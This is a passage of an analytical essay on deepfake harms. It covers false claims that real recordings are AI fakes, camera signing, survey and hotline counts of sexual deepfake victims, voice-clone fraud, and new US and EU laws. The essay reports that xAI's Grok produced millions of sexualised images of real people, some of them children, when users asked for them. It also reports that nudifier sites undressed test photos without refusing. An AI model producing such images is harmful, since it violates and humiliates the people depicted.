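Lawyers have tried the same argument, with poor results so far. In 2023 a family suing Tesla over a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance software wanted to use a video of Elon Musk discussing the technology at a 2016 conference. The video had been on YouTube for years. Βλαχάκης reports that Tesla's lawyers said Musk's statements might be deepfakes because his fame made him a frequent target. Judge Evette Pennypacker called the argument "deeply troubling" and ordered Musk to testify under oath.

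The encyclopedia entry *Liar's dividend* describes a similar attempt by the lawyer for Guy Reffitt, who was charged with bringing a handgun to the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The lawyer argued that some of the evidence might be AI-generated. Reffitt's son testified against him, and the jury convicted him.

A liar's dividend is hard to obtain in court, because a judge can demand a reason for doubting a recording and lawyers can question the person who made it. In American federal courts, the party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, and testimony from someone who was present can be sufficient. Voters who see a politician's denial online don't have these checks to help them.

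Calling real evidence fake can still help a liar in court if it makes the case more expensive. A large company can pay an expert to authenticate a recording, but a tenant suing a landlord may not be able to afford one and may have to drop the recording. A list of cases that liars lost would not show these costs.

### Witnesses and signed recordings

The calculation also shows why corroboration works so well. Suppose viewers are 78% sure that a recording is real after hearing a denial, and a witness who was in the room then confirms it. If such witnesses confirm real recordings nine times as often as fakes, viewers should now be about 97% sure. A second recording from another phone would have a similar effect. Thousands of witnesses could contradict Trump's claim about the Detroit crowd, but the only witnesses to a bribe are usually the two people involved, who both have reason to lie.

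A technical remedy is to have cameras sign what they record. The camera attaches a provenance record, which is a tamper-evident note of when and how it made the file, and editing software adds any later changes to that record. The main standard for these records is C2PA. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, calculate how signing would change the credibility of unsigned recordings, assuming that forgers cannot fake a signature.

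In one of their cases, 30% of political recordings in circulation are fake. A detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine recordings. The table gives the chance that an unsigned recording is genuine if the detector does not flag it.

| Share of genuine recordings that carry a signature | Chance that an unsigned recording is real |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| Half | 92% |
| 90% | 69% |

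Signing makes a recording almost impossible to deny, but it also leads viewers to wonder why other recordings lack a signature, which makes those easier to deny. Darapaneni and colleagues regard this as a useful incentive to sign. Official footage and press photographs would carry signatures, but the most damaging recordings often come from a guest with a phone who sends the file through WhatsApp, which strips signature data by default. A whistleblower may also remove the signature on purpose, since it could identify the device. Widespread signing could therefore protect politicians' own videos while making leaks about them easier to dismiss.

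Newsrooms that people trust can partly solve this by authenticating a leak and signing the published copy. They would have to do so before the denial spreads, and caution may delay them. Chesney and Citron expected journalists to hold back real stories for fear of being fooled, in which case the guilty person would not have to deny anything.

### What to count

To forecast the liar's dividend, researchers should list the genuine, damaging recordings that surface in each election, since counting deepfakes will not help. For each recording, they should note whether the person recorded called it an AI fake and how long authentication took. They could then compare the polling losses of politicians who made that claim with the losses of those who denied the story in some other way. The comparison would be suggestive at best, because politicians choose their replies, and those with weak cases may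 choose differently.

Some recordings are never proven real or fake. Schiff and colleagues mention sex videos that allegedly showed a Malaysian deputy minister and a Brazilian governor, and whose authenticity remained disputed. Leaving out such cases would hide the unresolved doubt that a liar most wants, but counting them as successful lies would be unfair to people who may have told the truth.

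Suppose that in the same invented election, with 5 million voters, 2 million hear a genuine recording that would drive 3% of them, or 60,000, away from the politician. Blaming AI keeps 15,000 of those 60,000, but a plain denial would have kept 10,000, so most of the lost accountability in this example comes from ordinary lying. Being able to blame AI adds 5,000 votes, which is 0.2 points of the margin, or 0.1 points if those voters would otherwise have stayed at home.

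Viewers' starting belief is the number most likely to change. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) includes a survey question about how easy it would be to convince others that a real photo or video was AI-generated. Researchers could track part of any change in starting belief by asking this question every year. They could also show people an authentic recording of a scandal before any denial and measure belief in it. If that belief fell from 95% to 80%, a guilty politician would benefit from 15 points of added doubt even before denying the accusation.

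## What harm do fakes do when no public has to be persuaded?

A sexual deepfake hurts the person in it whether or not anyone believes it. Tech Policy Press' *How the AI Deepfake Boom Is Outpacing Europe's Safeguards* describes Laura, a British sex worker who was checking whether someone had leaked her photographs when she found a picture of herself kissing a celebrity. She knew the kiss had never happened, and she was used to putting lewd photos of herself online, but the fake still made her feel sick.

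If researchers tested that picture in a survey experiment, they might find that it convinced nobody, but Laura would feel just as sick. Persuasion experiments measure effects on viewers, and most of the harm here falls on the person in the picture, so evidence of weak persuasion doesn't change the forecast. The humiliation doesn't depend on anyone believing the picture is real, though belief can make things worse, for example if an employer is fooled. Deepfakes meant to win votes can humiliate people too, as Andrew Cuomo's video of Zohran Mamdani did, but most people in sexual deepfakes are not running for office.

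### How many victims there are

The widest survey is *Non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery* (2024), in which Rebecca Umbach and colleagues questioned more than 16,000 adults in ten countries. About 2.2% reported being victims, and 1.8% reported being perpetrators. Both figures are probably too low, since victims can't report images they have never seen and perpetrators have reason to lie. But careless answers can greatly distort a rate this small. If one respondent in a hundred ticked "yes" by mistake, nearly half of the 2.2% would be errors.

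Deepfakes were then a small part of image-based sexual abuse. In *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), another multinational survey report, almost a quarter of respondents had experienced some form of it. Threats to share an intimate image were the most common form, and digitally altered images were the least common.

Young people report more of it. Thorn, an American nonprofit that builds technology to combat child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). One in eight knew someone who had been targeted with a deepfake nude, according to Thorn's *1 in 8 Teens Know Someone Targeted by Deepfake Nudes* (2025), and one in 17 had been targeted themselves, according to FOX 13's *AI deepfake pornography targeting teens is rising, new survey warns*. The second figure is the one to use in a forecast, because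 a hundred students in a school of 800 could all know the same victim. That figure rests on about 70 people, and it can't be compared directly with the 2.2%, which comes from adults, other countries and an earlier year.

Hotlines count reports or files, not people. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline for child sexual abuse images, found 3,440 AI-made abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Supply did grow sharply, but the count also depends on where analysts look, and one child can appear in many videos. The American hotline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, received 67,000 reports linked to generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported that most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found abuse images in data collected to train AI, so the roughly fifteenfold rise in reports is a very poor measure of growth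 in AI-made images.

Neither hotline covers adults, so there is no comparable official count for most of the people in Umbach's survey.

### The Grok wave

In late December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, let users of its chatbot Grok edit pictures on X. Users could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini, and Grok would post the result in the same thread.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
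|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | Nine days | Sexualised images of women that Grok posted on X | At least 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days from 29 December | Sexualised images of men, women and children | About 3 million of 4.6 million |
| Delft University of Technology | 19 February to 27 March | Public conversations in which someone asked Grok to sexualise a real person and it did | 1,526 of 50,041 (3%) |

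The newspaper's estimate comes from Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, sampled 20,000 images and used software to help sort them. It classed 12,995 as sexualised (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*) and scaled that share up to the total. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that an estimated 23,000 images showed children, which would be about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone could therefore put the true number between about 18,000 and 28,000.

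The last row of the table comes from Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. Its 3% is not directly comparable with the Center's 65%, so the fall does not show that the problem had almost gone away. The Center counted any image that looked sexualised, while Fontana and colleagues counted a case only if the user had explicitly asked for it and a person had confirmed it. Their software flagged 2,643 conversations, and the human reviewer rejected 42% of them. Cases still continued throughout the five weeks they studied, after X had tightened the feature twice. X limited it to paying users on 9 January, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*, and restricted it further on 14 January, although the separate Grok app reportedly kept undressing people in images.

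Within weeks, Indonesia and Malaysia announced that they would block Grok, and the European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on the duties of online platforms. Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, treat the episode as a test of whether existing European law was adequate. According to Techdirt, police in the United States arrested several people for making child abuse images with Grok, in some cases after X had reported them.

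### Who the targets are

In the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, 81% of the people Grok's users targeted looked feminine, and 86% of conversations were about one person. Celebrities and content creators each made up about a quarter of the targets, and private individuals made up 23%. The split by occupation is rough because the software that made it agreed with human reviewers only 52% of the time.

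In 2024, people made AI nudes of girls and young women at more than 500 South Korean schools and universities, according to a *Der Spiegel* report quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *Stop nudifying deepfakes*. The perpetrators shared the pictures in large Telegram groups and sometimes used them for blackmail.

The best source on politicians is *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), which searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures or covert photographs. It found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament.

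Much of that total depends on how broadly "associated with" is defined. Only eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual images of themselves online at the time, or about one in 35 of the women members. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which place a politician's portrait and biography next to a link to a tool that can digitally undress her. The remaining cases include forum requests and search results for pages that have since vanished, some of which may never have held an image. The audit does not cover private chats or fakes without a name attached. *Protect women from AI nudifier apps*, a campaign page by the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, reports sexualised deepfakes of 147 politicians across Europe, 138 of them women.

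### What it does to them

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to appear in a sexual deepfake, so evidence on the effects comes from testimony, interviews and surveys. The journalist Rana Ayyub wrote in HuffPost in 2018 that, after a pornographic deepfake of her spread in India, she went to hospital with palpitations and became much more careful about what she posted. Her account is clear evidence that a fake can lead a journalist to censor herself, but it cannot show how often that happens.

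Schools can add to the harm. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that a 13-year-old girl in Louisiana had attacked a boy on the school bus after AI-generated nudes of her circulated among her classmates. The school expelled her, and she spent more than ten weeks in an alternative school. No published survey appears to show how many victims change schools or stop attending.

Fontana and colleagues cite interviews with 75 people, in which victims of image-based sexual abuse described isolation and broken relationships long after the first shock. The interviews covered real images as well as fakes. People who agree to be interviewed may have suffered more, or recovered better, than those who don't.

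The most relevant figure for public life comes from HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse. Shultz and colleagues report its finding that 22% of women in politics who had experienced digital violence considered leaving politics. But digital violence also includes threats and insults, and the figure doesn't show how many women left. Researchers could better test whether fakes drive women out of politics by checking whether the women on the European lists run again as often as similar women who are not on them. The comparison would need to account for visibility, because visible politicians attract more fakes and also have more reason to stay.

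If some women do leave politics, or never stand for office, the harm to democracy could be considerable even if no voter changes their mind. Experiments on votes would not detect this harm, because they start from the candidates who are on the ballot.

### When only one person has to be deceived

Fraud with cloned voices and faces has to convince only the person with the money. Someone who phones 10,000 parents with a copy of their child's voice and fools ten of them has persuaded 0.1%, an effect too small for most survey experiments to distinguish from zero. If each of the ten sends $5,000, the caller makes $50,000.

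The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center gave AI its own section for the first time in its report for 2025. According to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), the centre received 22,364 complaints related to AI, with losses of $893 million. That is about $40,000 per complaint, and about 4% of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to online crime. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports. The AARP, an American organisation for older people, puts older adults' share at $352 million and lists cloned voices in "family in distress" calls among the scammers' methods.

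The FBI thinks the total may be too low, and it probably is, since a victim who never suspects a cloned voice won't mention one. The total also doesn't measure the losses caused by cloning. A victim may mention AI in a complaint because the fraudster sold a worthless "AI trading" scheme. Some of these victims would have lost money to an ordinary impostor, so the losses that AI added are smaller than the losses that involved it. In September 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, asked for comments on whether its rule against impersonation should also cover platforms whose advertising systems help scammers, according to Newsroom America.

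### Forecasting the number of victims

The votes formula multiplies an audience by the small share of it that a message persuades. Harassment needs a different calculation:

harm = people able to make such images × share who do × victims each × severity − harm that removal and prosecution prevent

Suppose that 1 million of the 5 million voters in the invented country know of a tool that makes fake nudes from photographs and could use it. If 1% of them use it in a given year, each on two people, there are 20,000 victims.

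| Change to the case | Victims per year |
|---|---|
| None | 20,000 |
| 4 million people can use a tool | 80,000 |
| The same, but the 3 million newcomers are a quarter as likely to do it | 35,000 |
| Each maker targets five people | 50,000 |
| Fear of prosecution stops a quarter of makers | 15,000 |

The first case gives 0.4% of adults a year. If nobody became a victim twice, it would take five or six years at that rate to reach the 2.2% in the ten-country survey, so the invented numbers are at least a plausible size.

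Cheaper tools increase the total harm because they let more people make images, and no later step offsets the increase. The sceptics' argument that extra propaganda mostly competes for the same readers doesn't hold here. Someone who wants a nude picture of a particular classmate can't find an existing one, and the picture does damage even if only the classmate and three friends see it. Twice as many makers should mean roughly twice as many victims, or somewhat fewer if the newcomers are less determined.

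Fakes are now very easy and cheap to make. Fontana and colleagues describe four steps that making and publishing one used to require: finding a tool, getting a photograph of the target, making the image in private and posting it somewhere else. Grok combined them in one public reply. Dedicated websites have also lowered the price. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports a test of ten such sites with an AI-generated photograph of a person who does not exist. None refused it because of its content, and six produced a nude for free.

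Traffic gives a rough idea of demand. The ten most-visited sites drew more than 38 million visits worldwide in October 2026, 6.3 million of them from the EU. A year earlier, ten leading sites had drawn just over 10 million, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. The two lists may not contain the same sites, so the true growth is uncertain. Visits also don't measure how many images were made, since some visitors make none and others make dozens.

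The share of people who do it is the hardest input to measure. In the Grok data, 4.2% of people who asked for an image got a sexualised image of a real person. That overstates the share among the general public, since most people never ask Grok for pictures, but it counts only what people were willing to do in public under their own account. The number of victims per user varies widely. Of the 839 users responsible, 669 had one case each, while the nine most active had about 34 each, together a fifth of all cases. Stopping a few people would therefore prevent many cases, provided they don't open new accounts.

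Severity should be forecast separately for each situation, because a single score would hide the differences between them. For illustration, 12,000 of the 20,000 victims might appear in images that never leave the maker's phone, 7,000 in images that spread among people they know, and 1,000 in images used to blackmail them. These figures are invented, and no survey supplies real ones. The split matters because removal can help only the second and third groups, and it helps them less than one might expect. Suppose an image gets half of its views on the first day and half of the remaining views on each later day. If the victim finds it after one day and the platform takes two more days to remove it, seven-eighths of the views have already happened.

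### What the laws have changed

The American Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites that month. Its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells victims where to complain if a platform misses the deadline.

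The best early evidence on the law comes from before the removal duty began. A week after the House of Representatives passed the bill, MrDeepfakes, then one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, lost a key service provider and closed. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines three other forums, two of which were already larger than MrDeepfakes had been. It uses activity in each forum's other pornographic sections to predict how much deepfake activity there would have been without the vote and the closure. In all three forums, actual activity stayed at or above the prediction for months.

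This does not show that the law failed, because the data end in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to remove anything. Activity on one forum had also begun to rise before the House voted. On another, the count included everything users had tagged as AI-generated, which may include pictures of people who don't exist. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro established that the announcement of a law and the loss of a famous site were not enough to deter people. Repeating the analysis with data from after May 2026 would test the law more directly.

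Platforms have a poor record of voluntarily removing non-consensual sexual images. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which researchers reported such images to X. Within three weeks, X had removed none of the images reported as non-consensual, but it acted quickly on those reported for copyright infringement. According to Shultz and colleagues, EU law sets no fixed deadline for removal. They also found that more than three months after authorities seized the deepfake site CFAKE in June 2026, Google still listed its pages for ten members of the European Parliament.

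The EU has instead targeted the tools. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has prohibited the sale or use in the EU of systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* adds that the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to keep the apps off their services.

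On the first day of the EU's ban on AI "nudification", nine of the ten most-visited sites were still open to visitors in Germany and Italy, and the only one that seemed to have gone was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament whom deepfakes have targeted, compared the ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". One day is too short to judge the ban, but enforcement will be hard because the sites' main safeguard is a box in which users confirm that they have consent. A regulator who tests a site with a picture of an invented person can't prove that it would undress a real person without permission.

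If every site closed, people could still get the software. At least two of the sites send photographs to a model labelled Qwen, which its maker, Alibaba, lets anyone download. According to The Next Web, the research group AI Forensics found that only 3% of the small image-editing apps it audited on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, moderated their own output. Banning the easy tools could still prevent a lot of harm, since a teenager who would use a free website may not install a model at home. In the invented country, cutting the number of people with a tool from 4 million back to 1 million would mean 15,000 to 60,000 fewer victims a year.

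American states may find that approach harder. Minnesota passed its own ban on undressing tools, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it as unconstitutional. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, a critic of Grok, thinks the company has a good case because the law is so broad. A law against publishing the images is easier to defend, but it doesn't reduce the number of people who can make them.
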